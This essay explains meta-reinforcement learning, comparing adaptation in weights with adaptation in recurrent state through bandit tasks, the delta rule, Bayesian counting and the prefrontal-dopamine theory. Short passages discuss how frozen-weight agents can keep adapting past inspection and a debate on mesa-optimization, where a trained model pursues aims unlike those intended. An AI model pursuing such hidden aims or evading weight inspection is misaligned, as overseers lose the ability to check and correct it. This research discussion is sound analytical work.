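# Learning in activations and learning in weights: why behaviour alone cannot locate the adaptive mechanism in meta-trained agents

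## Weights, recurrent state and what counts as learning

A neural network can adapt to experience in two ways. Training can change the strengths of the connections between its units, called weights, or the weights can stay fixed while the network's activity retains information about past events that changes its later responses. Textbooks mostly reserve the word "learning" for changes to weights. Yet a network trained on many related tasks can keep improving at new ones with its weights fixed, in which case the adaptation must occur in its activity. The same distinction applies to animals, whose performance might improve through altered synapses, ongoing neural activity or both. Someone who observes only the behaviour may be unable to tell these mechanisms apart.

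### A bandit with two arms

The two-armed bandit is a convenient toy problem. A player chooses between two levers, or arms. Each gives a reward of 1 with some fixed probability and 0 otherwise, and the player knows neither probability. The player has a hundred pulls to divide between finding out which arm is better and using the one that looks better so far.

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, gave this problem to a neural network. Their program drew the two payout probabilities independently, each uniformly between 0 and 1, kept them constant for 100 pulls, and then started again with a fresh pair. Each bandit is a task, and one run of 100 pulls is an episode. (Usage varies. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, use "trial" for an agent's whole stay in one task, which may contain several episodes, while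 Wang and colleagues use it for a single pull.)

The network consists of simple units. Each unit multiplies every input by a number called a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. In a recurrent network the units' activity at one time step also serves as input at the next, which gives the network a memory. Call the pattern of activity at step t the state, h_t. Write θ for all the weights together, and x_t for the new input, which here consists of the last action, the reward it brought and the number of the pull. Then

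h_t = F(h_{t−1}, x_t; θ), and the probabilities of the two actions are π(h_t; θ).

If θ stays constant, so do the functions F and π, and any information the agent has gained about the current bandit must be in h. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes agents in general this way, with an internal state, a function that updates it, and a policy that turns it into an action. The description does not require a neural network, so a gambler who keeps a tally on paper and never changes the method of reading it is also adapting through state.

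Transformers, the networks behind most language models, process each new input together with stored results from earlier inputs in the context window, a limited stretch of recent history. Because the window is limited, Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, treat the context as whatever past interactions, demonstrations, retrieved memories or summaries fit into a fixed budget. Here, "state" covers both recurrent activity and a transformer's stored results.

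Wang and colleagues trained their network for 20,000 episodes with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, which adjusts weights to increase reward. They then set the learning rate to zero and ran the network on 300 new bandits, resetting its state at the start of each. The network still tried the arms and came to favour the better one. In their words, "the weights are frozen, but the activations are changing".

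The outer loop is the slow procedure that changes weights across many tasks, and the inner loop is the fast adaptation within one task. This kind of training is called meta-training, or meta-reinforcement learning when the outer loop learns from reward. The inner loop can store what it learns in the weights or in the recurrent state. Some meta-trained systems adapt to a new task by taking a few more training steps on their weights, while the bandit network adapts through its recurrent state. The next section explains how the outer loop produces a network that can learn this way.

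Reward drives the outer loop during training, and that network also receives it as an ordinary input both during and after training. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward input, performance fell to chance, as expected if the inner loop depends on it. Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, ran a similar simulation and points out that the weights stay constant within each episode, even during training. Improvement between the first and last pulls of an episode therefore comes from the recurrent dynamics, even if the weights change before the next episode.

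### The delta rule and gradient descent

The outer loop's weight changes have a simple relative. Suppose a player keeps a running estimate V of what an arm pays. After each pull of that arm, with outcome r, the delta rule moves the estimate towards the outcome:

V becomes V + a(r − V).

The term in brackets is the prediction error, and a, between 0 and 1, is the learning rate. With V = 0.5 and a = 0.1, a win raises the estimate to 0.55 and a loss lowers it to 0.45. Each later pull of the arm reduces the influence of earlier outcomes, multiplying it by 1 − a.

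Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner's 1972 model of classical conditioning applies the same idea to several cues at once. An animal hears a tone or sees a light, and food either follows or does not. Let x_i be 1 when cue i is present and 0 when it is absent, and let w_i be the strength of the association between that cue and food. The animal's prediction is the sum V = Σ w_i x_i. As a textbook chapter, Gershman Lab's *Learning to predict*, shows, their rule for changing the strengths falls out of an attempt to reduce squared error. Take the error to be E = ½(r − V)². A small change in w_i changes V by x_i times as much, so the slope of E with respect to w_i is −(r − V)x_i. Gradient descent moves each weight a small step against its slope, which gives

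change in w_i = a(r − V)x_i.

This is the Rescorla-Wagner rule. If the inputs only mark which arm the player pulled, one x_i is 1 at a time, and the rule reduces to the delta rule for that arm. According to *A Temporal-Difference Model of Classical Conditioning*, the engineers Widrow and Hoff originally described the rule as a learning procedure for connectionist networks (an older name for neural networks).

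Because the cues are added together, one cue can limit how much strength another gains, an effect that a separate delta rule for each cue would miss. If a tone already predicts food, its weight is close to 1. When the tone and a light are then presented together and followed by food, the prediction is still close to 1, so the error is close to 0 and the light gains almost no strength. Animals show this effect, which psychologists call blocking.

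We can fairly call this kind of network training associative. Each weight belongs to a connection between an input and an output. LibreTexts' *New Powers of Old Networks* gives the change in a weight as the product of learning rate, input activity and output error. When the outcome exceeds the prediction, connections from the active inputs get stronger.

The exact match with Rescorla and Wagner, however, holds for a linear predictor with a single layer of weights. Deeper networks need backpropagation, which uses the chain rule to calculate how much each interior weight contributed to an error measured only at the output, carrying the error backwards through the weights of the later layers. In a recurrent network it also carries the error backwards through time, so an outcome at pull 40 can alter weights because of what the network stored at pull 3. Wang and colleagues ran it over all 100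 pulls. The update still multiplies incoming activity by an error signal for the receiving unit and sums the results over time steps, but that signal depends on the rest of the network, and neither the activity nor the signal need correspond to any cue or outcome in the world.

The objective is also different. The actor-critic method trained the bandit network to collect reward. One output predicts future reward, and, as Jensen explains, training makes an action more probable when it led to more reward than predicted. Training therefore still uses a prediction error, but squared error enters the objective only through the reward prediction.

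Even where "associative" is a fair description of the outer loop, it need not describe the inner one. *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that the algorithm that runs in a network's activations can have very different properties from the algorithm that trained its weights. An associative training rule does not rule out an inner loop that counts, or that estimates the rate at which events occur, as some psychologists believe animals do.

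### Counting wins and losses

Counting is the basis of the best possible play. A Bayes-optimal learner starts from a prior, which specifies how likely each kind of task is before any evidence. In the running example, every payout probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After each pull, the learner updates these beliefs by Bayes's rule and chooses the arm that maximises expected total reward over the remaining pulls. No strategy earns more on average across bandits drawn from that prior. Another strategy may still earn more by luck on a particular bandit, and a learner that is optimal for one family of tasks may do poorly on another.

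The order of wins and losses on an arm makes no difference to this learner's beliefs. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) works through the case of a single coin of unknown bias. The predicted probability of heads is (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2), so a head followed by a tail leaves the predictor in the same state as a tail followed by a head. A sufficient statistic is a summary of the past that keeps everything relevant to the next prediction or choice. For the two-armed bandit, four numbers are enough: the wins and losses on each arm. Ten pulls can produce 1,048,576 different histories but only 286 different sets of counts.

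A single estimate per arm would not be enough. If the left arm has paid out on 30 of 60 pulls and the right arm is untried, both have an expected payout of one half, but the right arm might be far better, and forty pulls remain to find out and benefit. A delta rule with a constant learning rate does not record how much evidence V is based on. Conditioning experiments show the same limitation in the Rescorla-Wagner rule. Animals that first meet a cue many times without food are slower to learn about it later, even though they neither expected nor received food on those early occasions and so had no prediction error to learn from. The Gershman Lab chapter explains this with a Bayesian version of the rule that also tracks uncertainty about each weight and lowers the learning rate as that uncertainty shrinks.

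The bandit counts behave in much the same way. After n pulls of an arm, the next outcome moves the estimate (wins + 1)/(n + 2) by exactly 1/(n + 3) of the prediction error. So a learner that keeps counts can look from outside like one that applies a delta rule with a falling learning rate.

An agent must still compute the best action from the counts. *The Gittins Index* (2025) covers the version of the problem in which each later reward is worth a constant fraction less than the one before. In this version, each arm's state is the current belief about its payout. The best policy is to compute a number called the Gittins index for each arm separately and pull the arm with the higher index.

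The information worth storing depends on the family of tasks. Wang and colleagues also trained networks on bandits whose two payout probabilities always add up to one. A win on the left then gives the same information as a loss on the right, so two totals are enough, instead of separate totals for wins and losses on each side.

### Location, algorithm and performance

Suppose an agent wins half of its early pulls on a new bandit and three quarters of its later ones. The improvement could come from a change in its weights, its state, or both. In the notation above, in-weight learning means that θ changes in response to experience. In-context learning stores the evidence in h, or in the contents of a context window, without changing θ. An agent can learn in both ways at once.

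A recurrent network's state changes at every step, whether or not the change is useful, so a change in state is not enough to show learning. Run and Ding require the context to carry evidence that the model can use to alter later decisions in a direction that suits the task. Moeini, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, expect performance to improve as information about the task accumulates. They also report a hypothesis that early meta-trained agents worked out which training tasks a new task resembled and then acted as if they were in one of those. A sceptic might call this recognition rather than learning, which raises serious doubt about how such agents would cope with unfamiliar tasks. The objection does not change where the adaptive mechanism is located, because an agent with fixed weights would still have to hold the result of its recognition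 in its state.

Which algorithm an agent runs, where it stores the results and how well it performs are separate matters. The V of a delta rule could be a connection strength or the activity of a unit, and a recurrent state could hold running averages or counts. The frozen network of Wang and colleagues lost less reward than Thompson sampling and UCB, two standard hand-designed strategies, and more than a player using Gittins indices, but this ranking doesn't show what the network computes. Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, compared networks that all chose near-optimally and found that some had internal states much closer to the compact Bayesian summary than others.

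The location of the adaptive mechanism matters in practice to anyone who inspects an agent's weights, freezes them and deploys it. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, reported that their agent could still adapt to new tasks with its weights frozen. Freezing therefore fixes the mapping from histories to behaviour, but not the behaviour itself. This is a weaker guarantee, since an inspector can test only a few of the histories that the agent will meet. Comparing the weights before and after a month of use would not show what the agent had learned in that month. An inspector would need to have saved its activations or context and examine those.

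Beck and colleagues imagine a robot cook that has to find out where a particular household keeps its pots and spices. Meta-training might prepare the robot to fine-tune its weights quickly in the new kitchen, or it might give the robot a complete learning procedure to run there. If the robot holds the layout in its state, wiping the state returns it to its factory behaviour. If it has fine-tuned its weights, a restart doesn't undo the learning, and the owner needs a copy of the old weights to restore it. Run and Ding discuss a risk for the state-based robot, which is that accurate context can become outdated. If the household rearranges its cupboards, the robot may go on acting on last week's evidence, even though its weights haven't changed since they passed inspection.

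## How training the weights produces a learner in the recurrent state

A recurrent meta-RL agent acquires its internal learning procedure through training rather than from code written by programmers. The programmers choose a family of tasks, a network with memory and a measure of success, then train the network with an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm. Two groups published this method in November 2016. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, treated the design of a fast learning algorithm as itself a reinforcement-learning problem, hence the name. Wang and colleagues, whose bandit network has served as the example so far, extended a method introduced by Sepp Hochreiter and colleagues in 2001. Hochreiter's group trained a recurrent network on related prediction problems and gave it the correct answer to each problem one step late. Wang's group replaced the answers with rewards,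 which show how well an action turned out but not which action would have been best.

### The training loop

For the bandit, training repeats five steps:

1. Draw a task at random from the family, which here means two new payout probabilities.
2. Reset the network's state to a fixed starting value.
3. Let the network act. At each pull it receives its last action and the reward that followed, updates its state and chooses again.
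4. After the last pull, add up the reward.
5. Adjust the weights so that actions that led to more reward than predicted become more probable. Then return to step 1.

In practice the program usually pools many tasks before each adjustment.

Duan and colleagues also wanted agents that improve over several attempts at the same problem. In one of their tasks, the agent searches a random maze for a hidden target, gaining 1 point for reaching it and losing 0.04 points at every time step. The agent runs the same maze more than once, so the best plan is to explore efficiently on the first run and go straight to the target on later ones. Two details of the procedure make this plan learnable. First, the recurrent state carries over between runs and resets only when the maze changes, and an extra input marks the end of each run. Second, the outer loop maximises total reward over all the runs in a maze.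 If it maximised the reward of each run separately, training would discourage a detour that helps only the next run. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that maximising the total implicitly encourages exploration, so the programmer need not add a bonus for it.

Wang and colleagues tested a trained agent on a bandit task in which gaining information means giving up immediate reward. The bandit has eleven arms, and each episode lasts five pulls. One of the first ten arms gives a reward of 5 and the other nine give 1, and the position of the good arm changes between episodes. The eleventh arm never gives more than 1, but the exact amount encodes the position of the good arm. Pulling it first yields 0.55 on average, compared with 1.4 for a random choice among the other ten, but it lets the agent earn 5 on each of the remaining four pulls, for an expected total of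 20.55. Trying the ten arms one by one, and staying with the good one once found, earns 11 on average. The trained agent pulled the eleventh arm first and then went directly to the good one. Thompson sampling, which chooses each arm with the probability that it is the best, searched through the ten arms instead, because the eleventh arm never has the highest reward.

### What memory, reward and variety contribute

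Without memory, a network with fixed weights could react at most to the latest pull. It might repeat an arm after a win and switch after a loss. On the running example's two-armed bandit, this rule earns about 59 rewards per 100 pulls in the long run, while a player who knew the better arm from the start would average 67. The rule beats guessing, but after a single loss it abandons an arm that had paid out 30 times in a row as readily as one that has never paid. Recurrence lets the network use the earlier pulls as well.

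The network has to receive the reward as an input because the outer loop's weight changes come too late to help within an episode. This is why Wang and colleagues' network fell to chance without that input, even though the training algorithm still received the reward. Left and right are equally good on average across thousands of bandits, so learning a fixed preference would not help. The last action has to be available too, since a win is of little use without a record of which arm produced it. Wang and Kurth-Nelson note in their 2018 work on the prefrontal cortex that any input that reliably accompanies reward, such as the taste of juice, could take the place of an explicit reward value.

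An agent needs to adapt because it is trained on a family of tasks. Ortega and colleagues observe that an agent trained in only one maze learns the solution to that maze, which its weights can store in full. Likewise, if the left arm paid out 80% of the time in every episode, the outer loop could produce a network that always chooses left. Duan and colleagues state the general condition that different tasks must require different strategies. When they do, the agent has to act on its evidence about which task it faces.

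Resetting the state keeps evidence about one bandit from carrying over to the next. It also gives every episode the same starting point, which Ortega and colleagues need for the mathematical argument that follows.

### Why the optimum is Bayesian

Ortega and colleagues argue that if this kind of training fully succeeds, the trained network must behave like a Bayesian learner, even though nobody programmed Bayes's rule into it. Their argument is easiest to follow for a network that only predicts.

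Suppose a program picks one of two coins with equal probability and tosses it twice. One coin lands heads 80% of the time and the other 20%. A network sees the first toss, but not which coin was picked, and has to give the probability that the second toss is heads. Out of 1,000 such sequences, about 500 will begin with heads, 400 of them from the 80% coin and 100 from the 20% coin. About 340 of those 500 (80% of 400 plus 20% of 100), or 68%, will continue with another head.

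Bayes's rule gives the same figure. The first head raises the probability of the heads-heavy coin from 0.5 to 0.8, and 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Because of how the program generates the training data, the frequencies after each history already reflect the Bayesian calculation, and the network only has to match them.

Minimising the training loss moves the network's predictions towards those frequencies. The loss is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the actual outcome. After one head, predicting another head with probability 0.68 gives an average loss of 0.627 (with natural logarithms). Predicting 0.8, as if the coin were certainly the heads-heavy one, gives 0.667, and predicting 0.5 gives 0.693.

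In general, let k be the task, P(k) the frequency with which the program draws it, x a whole sequence of observations, and q(x) the probability that the network assigns to that sequence. The expected loss is

L = Σ_k P(k) Σ_x P(x | k) [−log q(x)].

The network does not receive k, so q(x) is the same whichever task produced x. It is therefore possible to sum over the tasks first, which gives

L = −Σ_x P(x) log q(x), where P(x) = Σ_k P(k) P(x | k).

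This is the cross-entropy between P and q, and a standard result of information theory is that it reaches its minimum when q = P. For predictions made one step at a time, the minimum requires

q(next | past) = Σ_k P(k | past) P(next | k, past).

The right-hand side is the posterior predictive probability. It averages the correct predictions for each task, weighted by that task's probability given the evidence so far. Ortega and colleagues describe the Bayesian update as "amortized", meaning that training does the work in advance. After training, the network needs only its usual step from one state to the next.

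Choosing actions is harder than predicting, because the agent's own choices determine what data it sees. But the link to Bayes is more direct, because the outer loop optimises the same expected total reward that defines a Bayes-optimal policy. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) describes meta-RL as replacing the search over all possible policies in that definition with a search over the weights of one network. In Ortega and colleagues' version, training begins with random actions and gradually moves towards those with the highest estimated value, so that the estimates have time to improve before the agent relies on them.

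If training instead rewards the network for predicting the actions of experts who know which task they are in, the optimal strategy is Thompson sampling. This is also Bayesian, but it does not maximise expected reward, as the eleven-armed bandit showed.

### When the conditions fail

The argument concerns a network at the minimum of the loss, and Ortega and colleagues call the assumption that training reaches this minimum "very strong". For the argument to hold in practice, the network must be able to represent the optimal function, its state must have room for a sufficient statistic, training must sample enough tasks and converge, and the test tasks must come from the training distribution.

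The recurrent state rarely runs out of room in coin tasks, because many histories lead to the same counts. In a task family where every detail of the order matters, the number of histories the network has to tell apart can grow exponentially with episode length.

The experiments of Duan and colleagues show what a failure of convergence looks like. They trained agents on bandits with 5, 10 or 50 arms and compared them with strategies from the research literature, including an approximation to the Gittins index. With 10 arms and 100 pulls, the trained agent averaged 83.5 rewards and the Gittins player 82.8. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, it averaged 438.9 against 463.7. A network that was too small could have explained the gap. To check, they trained the same architecture by supervised learning to copy the Gittins player's choices, and it then did as well as the Gittins player. The network could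 therefore represent the better strategy, and the outer loop had failed to find it. (The small lead with 10 arms does not mean that the agent beat the Bayes-optimal strategy. The discounted problem that the Gittins index solves has no fixed end, and these games did.)

The same pattern appeared in more complex tasks, which used random environments with ten situations and five actions. The trained agent did better than every hand-designed method when it had 10 runs to learn in, but worse than the best of them when it had 100. Duan and colleagues suggest that it did better with 10 runs because it exploited more readily. Ten runs are too few to estimate such an environment well, and an agent trained for exactly that length can stop exploring sooner.

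Even after successful training, a change in the task distribution can hurt performance. The networks that Wang and colleagues trained on arms whose payout probabilities added up to one did worse on independent arms than networks trained on independent arms, presumably because they still treated a loss on the left arm as evidence that the right arm was better. The effect of a change depended on the training tasks. Networks trained on easy pairs (0.1 and 0.9) did well on hard pairs (0.4 and 0.6), but training on hard pairs transferred rather poorly to easy ones. The optimality argument doesn't cover these cases or episodes longer than those in training.

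A strategy that is optimal on average can still do badly in some cases. Ortega and colleagues warn that minimising expected loss ignores how much the loss varies, which leaves a strategy brittle if the training simulator misrepresents the world.

The argument constrains only an agent's outputs, which limits what it can tell us about the mechanism behind them. Two networks that reach the minimum must give nearly the same predictions after any likely history, but their states can be structured differently, and Ortega and colleagues note that training from different random starting weights does produce different structures. The argument also leaves open how close real training comes to the optimum. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues found that trained and Bayes-optimal agents behaved alike on a set of prediction and bandit tasks.

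### Dopamine as the outer loop

In 2018 Wang and Kurth-Nelson proposed that the brain contains a similar arrangement. According to the standard theory of reward learning, bursts of the neurotransmitter dopamine signal reward prediction errors, which strengthen or weaken synapses so that rewarded actions become more likely. But recordings from the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, had shown that the activity of some neurons tracks recent choices, recent rewards and the current value of each option. The brain therefore seemed to have two reinforcement-learning systems, one working through synapses and the other through activity.

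One suggestion is that dopamine-driven learning in the synapses trains a second learning system, which works through prefrontal activity. The prefrontal cortex, together with the parts of the basal ganglia and thalamus that connect to it, corresponds to the recurrent network. Dopamine provides the outer loop's error signal, and the animal meets the family of related tasks over its life. Over many tasks, dopamine tunes the synapses until the network's activity can learn by itself. From day to day, the animal would then adapt to a new problem mainly through this activity, with synaptic change playing a smaller role.

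The proposal rests on simulations of published experiments, nearly all of which used the same simple recurrent network with its weights frozen during testing. Several of the simulations were meant to show that the inner procedure differs from the outer one. The clearest case is the learning rate. In an experiment by Timothy Behrens and colleagues, people chose between two options whose payout probabilities held steady in some periods and kept shifting in others. People learned faster in the shifting periods, which makes sense because old evidence goes out of date sooner. The simulated network did the same after training on episodes with varying volatility. Its estimated learning rates were orders of magnitude larger than the outer loop's rate of 0.00005. That comparison is a little loose, since the inner rate scales changes in a payout estimate and the outer rate scales changes in connection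 strengths. The stronger evidence is that the inner rate rose and fell with the volatility while the weights stayed fixed.

Wang and colleagues had found the same effect in 2016. They fitted Rescorla-Wagner models to their network's choices, and a model whose learning rate could differ between blocks of episodes fitted better than one with a single rate. As a control, they fitted the same models to a real Rescorla-Wagner learner with a constant rate, and letting the rate vary did not improve the fit. Adding a parameter for unexplained choices also improved the fit to the network, so the network's procedure was probably not exactly Rescorla-Wagner with an adjustable rate.

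Another simulation was based on Harry Harlow's 1949 experiment on learning to learn. Harlow gave monkeys a choice between two unfamiliar objects, one of which always covered food, and brought out a new pair after six choices. At first the monkeys needed many choices to settle on the right object. After long practice they needed just one, because either outcome of the first choice reveals which object is right. Wang and Kurth-Nelson replaced the objects with pictures on a simulated screen, and trained networks reached the same one-trial performance. In the 2016 version the test pictures had never appeared in training, so the weights could not have stored which ones were rewarded. Only 14 of the 50 networks in the 2018 study reached maximum performance, and the published learning curve is an average over those 14.

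The two-step task tests for something closer to planning. The player first chooses between two actions. In the 2016 version, action A leads to room 1 three times out of four and otherwise to room 2, and action B does the reverse. Only one of the rooms usually gives a reward. Suppose the player chooses B, lands in room 1 even though B usually leads to room 2, and gets a reward. A model-free learner, which only strengthens rewarded actions, will tend to choose B again. A model-based learner uses the task's structure and switches to A because A leads to room 1 more often. The trained networks switched to A, although a model-free algorithm had trained them.

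These networks may not be planning. The links between actions and rooms stayed the same throughout training, so the weights could instead encode a fixed rule such as "after a win in room 1, choose A", which involves no looking ahead. Wang and colleagues acknowledged other interpretations of the pattern. Wang and Kurth-Nelson ruled out one model-free alternative by analysing choices over several previous trials. But the evidence still consists of choices, and any process that maps the same histories to the same choices would pass the test.

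The theory also explains a puzzling finding about dopamine. In an experiment by Ethan Bromberg-Martin and colleagues, monkeys looked at targets on the left or right, only one of which gave juice, and the rewarded side switched from time to time. After a monkey found that one target had changed, its dopamine response to the other target changed as well, before it had experienced any new outcome there. A simple error-driven learner would have had to try the other target before its response changed. In the simulation, the recurrent network supplies the prediction used to compute the error, so the error reflects the switch once the network's state does. In the two-step task, the errors of one trained network closely followed those of a model-based algorithm (r² = 0.89) and were unrelated to those of a model-free one.

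The last simulation is the most relevant to telling the two kinds of learning apart. In earlier experiments, blocking dopamine activity while animals received food from one lever reduced their preference for that lever, and stimulating dopamine when a lever gave no food increased their preference for it. The usual explanation is that dopamine altered synapses. Wang and Kurth-Nelson fed the prediction error into their network as an input in place of the reward, raised or lowered it artificially, and obtained similar shifts in preference with the weights frozen. If dopamine both changes synapses and carries information about recent rewards, even manipulating it directly may not show where the learning takes place.

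These simulations show that the mechanism could produce the findings, but not that the brain uses it. Wang and Kurth-Nelson aimed to reproduce qualitative patterns rather than fit data closely, and mostly modelled the whole prefrontal cortex as one uniform network. The theory makes testable predictions. Disrupting dopamine signals during initial training should prevent model-based behaviour from developing, and inactivating the prefrontal cortex should remove the model-based component from dopamine signals. Jensen counts a 2023 mouse experiment as further support.

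### Emergence or ordinary training

In 2020 the prefrontal theory started an argument among AI safety researchers on an online forum. A popular summary presented the results as one learning algorithm emerging spontaneously from another, and as evidence that mesa-optimization is hard to avoid. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) had coined that term in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* for the situation in which a trained model is itself an optimizer. The worry is that such a model could pursue aims different from those its training was meant to instil.

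One reason to find the results striking was that they seemed to require so little. Wang and Kurth-Nelson call the effect emergent and say that three broad conditions are sufficient for it: a recurrent network that receives its own actions and rewards, reinforcement learning on its weights, and a series of related tasks. Many future systems might meet all three. The inner procedure also seemed more capable than the algorithm that produced it, since it adjusted its own learning rate and appeared to use a model of the task.

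The main critic replied that none of this should surprise anyone who knows basic reinforcement-learning theory. In a bandit with unknown payouts, the best policy has to depend on past rewards. Reinforcement learning tends to find good policies on simple tasks, so the trained policy will depend on past rewards, much as an agent trained to play Pong will respond to the position of the ball. The result sounds more dramatic than it is because researchers call strategies for bandits "learning algorithms". The critic did not object to saying that the network learns in its activations, only to treating this as new evidence about how likely mesa-optimization is. If mesa-optimization requires an internal search over possible plans, good performance on a bandit is almost no evidence of it, because a simple rule could perform just as well.

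Defenders of the summary replied that experienced machine-learning researchers had thought the finding worth reporting, and that it was hard to see how an agent could find its way through new mazes without something that deserves to be called search. Some also thought that people who had not predicted the result could reasonably change their minds when they saw it.

The critic has the better case that the result is unsurprising. Ortega and colleagues had derived it for a fully optimised network a year earlier, and Duan and colleagues had designed their training to produce a fast learner. But the derivation assumes that training succeeds, and the 36 networks that fell short of the maximum on Harlow's task show that it sometimes doesn't. Only experiments can establish how often training succeeds.

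Ortega and colleagues describe how meta-training can arise spontaneously, without anyone setting up a family of tasks. In their example, a network with limited memory trains on a single unbroken stream of data. Because its memory can take only finitely many states, at least one of them must recur repeatedly if the stream is long enough. Each stretch between two returns to that state then works like an episode with a fixed starting state, and the condition of the data source at that moment serves as the hidden task. Training on the stream can therefore amount to meta-training without anyone intending it, and the designer has little control over what the network learns to adapt to. Ortega and colleagues regard the possible side effects as an open problem in AI safety.

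The 2020 argument was partly about whether a network learns a new task or only recognises it. If rainy days always come in pairs, a network that predicts the weather can store that fact in its weights and, after a first rainy day, correctly predict a second. If the length of wet spells varies from place to place, the network has to estimate the local pattern from recent days. With enough kinds of variation, its predictions become hard to tell from those of a general-purpose learner, and there is no sharp line between these cases. The bandit network is near the simple end because its tasks differ in only two numbers, and the weights can hold everything else about the problem before the first pull.

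## Why changing weights and changing state can produce the same behaviour

The delta rule does not specify which physical quantity stores its estimate. One agent can therefore follow the rule exactly by changing a connection strength, and another by changing its activations while every connection strength stays fixed. An observer cannot tell from their choices alone which agent is changing its connections.

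### The delta rule with and without weight changes

Take one arm of the bandit and a learning rate of 0.2. System A has a single connection with weight V. A constant input of 1 passes through it, so the output is V, the predicted payout. After each pull with outcome r, a training rule changes the weight:

V becomes V + 0.2(r − V).

System B has a unit with activity h and two connections that never change. One runs from the unit back to itself with a weight of 0.8, and the other brings in the reward with a weight of 0.2. At each pull,

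h becomes 0.8h + 0.2r.

Engineers call this a leaky unit because, without new input, it loses a fifth of its activity at every step. Multiplying out the rule for A gives 0.8V + 0.2r, which is the rule for B. If both systems start at 0.5 and the arm gives rewards of 1, 1 and 0, both predict 0.6, then 0.68, then 0.544. If they also turn predictions into choices in the same way, they will behave alike however long we observe them.

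The learning rate of 0.2 is also in a different place. In A it is part of a training rule applied to the network from outside, whereas in B it is a connection strength, which an outer loop could have tuned over thousands of earlier bandit tasks.

With two arms, one leaky unit per arm is not quite enough. Suppose the left unit stands at 0.68 and the player pulls the right arm. The left unit receives no reward and leaks to 0.544, exactly as if the left arm had just lost. A delta rule would have left that estimate alone. To match it, the network needs a gate, a signal g_i that equals 1 for the arm just pulled and 0 for the other:

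h_i becomes h_i + 0.2g_i(r − h_i).

With the gate open, this is the leaky unit again. With the gate closed, the unit passes its old value back to itself unchanged.

A gate multiplies one signal by another, which a unit that only adds up its inputs cannot do exactly. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a recurrent network with built-in gates. In *Meta-Learning with Backpropagation*, Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell (2001) meta-trained several recurrent architectures to learn new functions with fixed weights, and only the LSTM fully succeeded. They credited its linear loop with a weight of about 1, which can hold a value for a long time, and its gates, which control when new information enters the loop.

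An agent's estimate of a neglected arm may fade because an ungated leaky unit stores it. A training rule that shrinks the unused weight by a fifth at each pull would produce the same fading, so an observer could not tell from the fading alone which mechanism caused it.

### The Bayesian counter as a delta rule

Bayesian behaviour is no better a clue to the mechanism, because a learner that keeps counts can behave like a delta rule with a falling learning rate, as a little algebra shows.

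With the same uniform prior as before, the learner's belief about the payout probability p after w wins and l losses is a beta distribution. Its density is proportional to p^w(1 − p)^l, and its mean is the familiar estimate (w + 1)/(w + l + 2). For the outcomes 1, 1 and 0, the estimate runs from 0.5 to 2/3, 3/4 and 3/5. To see the delta rule in these numbers, write s for w + 1 and N for w + l + 2, so that the estimate is s/N. The next outcome adds r to s and 1 to N, and

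(s + r)/(N + 1) = s/N + (r − s/N)/(N + 1).

The right-hand side is the old estimate plus a fraction of the prediction error. N starts at 2, so the learning rates are 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and so on. If the first outcome is a win, the error is 1/2, and adding a third of that raises the estimate from 1/2 to 2/3.

A single weight could hold this estimate if the training rule lowered its learning rate on the same schedule, or a network with fixed weights could hold s and N in the activity of two units. Younger and colleagues found signs of a falling learning rate in one of their fixed-weight networks, meta-trained to learn quadratic functions. The network generated a signal roughly inversely proportional to the number of examples so far, which they believed gave early errors more influence.

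Choices can still reveal which of the two rules an agent follows, because a learner with a constant rate gives more weight to recent outcomes:

| Rule | Estimates after outcomes 1, 1, 0 | Estimates after outcomes 0, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Delta rule with constant rate 0.2 | 0.6, 0.68, 0.544 | 0.4, 0.52, 0.616 |
| Bayesian counter | 0.667, 0.75, 0.6 | 0.333, 0.5, 0.6 |

The counter ends at 0.6 in either order, while the constant-rate learner ends higher when the wins come last. But each row could describe at least two machines, one that stores its numbers in weights and one that stores them in activity. Neither fitting a learning rate to an agent's choices nor showing that the agent is Bayesian reveals which kind it is.

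### The general argument

The same construction works for any learner. Gather everything in the agent that changes with experience into one variable, z. This includes its weights, its activity and any running averages that its training rule keeps. With x_t again standing for the agent's input at step t, there are functions U (for update) and R (for readout) such that

z_t = U(z_{t−1}, x_t), and the action probabilities are R(z_t).

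If the weights change, U includes the whole training algorithm. If the update is random, U gives a probability for each possible next z, and the argument still holds.

For any agent that learns by changing its weights, we can build a second agent in which z consists entirely of activity. The second agent has fixed connections that compute U and R, and it starts from the same z_0. Whenever the two agents have the same z and receive the same input, U gives them the same next z and R gives them the same action probabilities. The environment responds only to their actions, so after the same inputs and actions, the next input has the same probabilities for both agents. By induction, every sequence of inputs and actions has the same probability for both agents, in every environment and for any length of test.

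Conversely, a training rule that computes U could keep all of z in the weights and let the activity die away after each step. Neither U nor R depends on whether z is stored in weights or in state. The two agents can also store different numbers: one could keep s and N while the other keeps the estimate and the learning rate, as long as each has an update and a readout that match what it stores.

*The Evolution of Learning Algorithms for Artificial Neural Networks* (Baxter, 2025; first appeared in 1992) treats the nodes and weights of a very small network as a single state. The network, produced by simulated evolution, has five nodes and two learnable weights, each of which is either +1 or −1 at any moment. Together, these seven values have 128 possible settings, and Baxter follows the network from one setting to the next. To teach the network a function, the program holds the input and output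 nodes at the desired values until the rest of the network settles. The network can learn all four functions from one two-valued input to one two-valued output.

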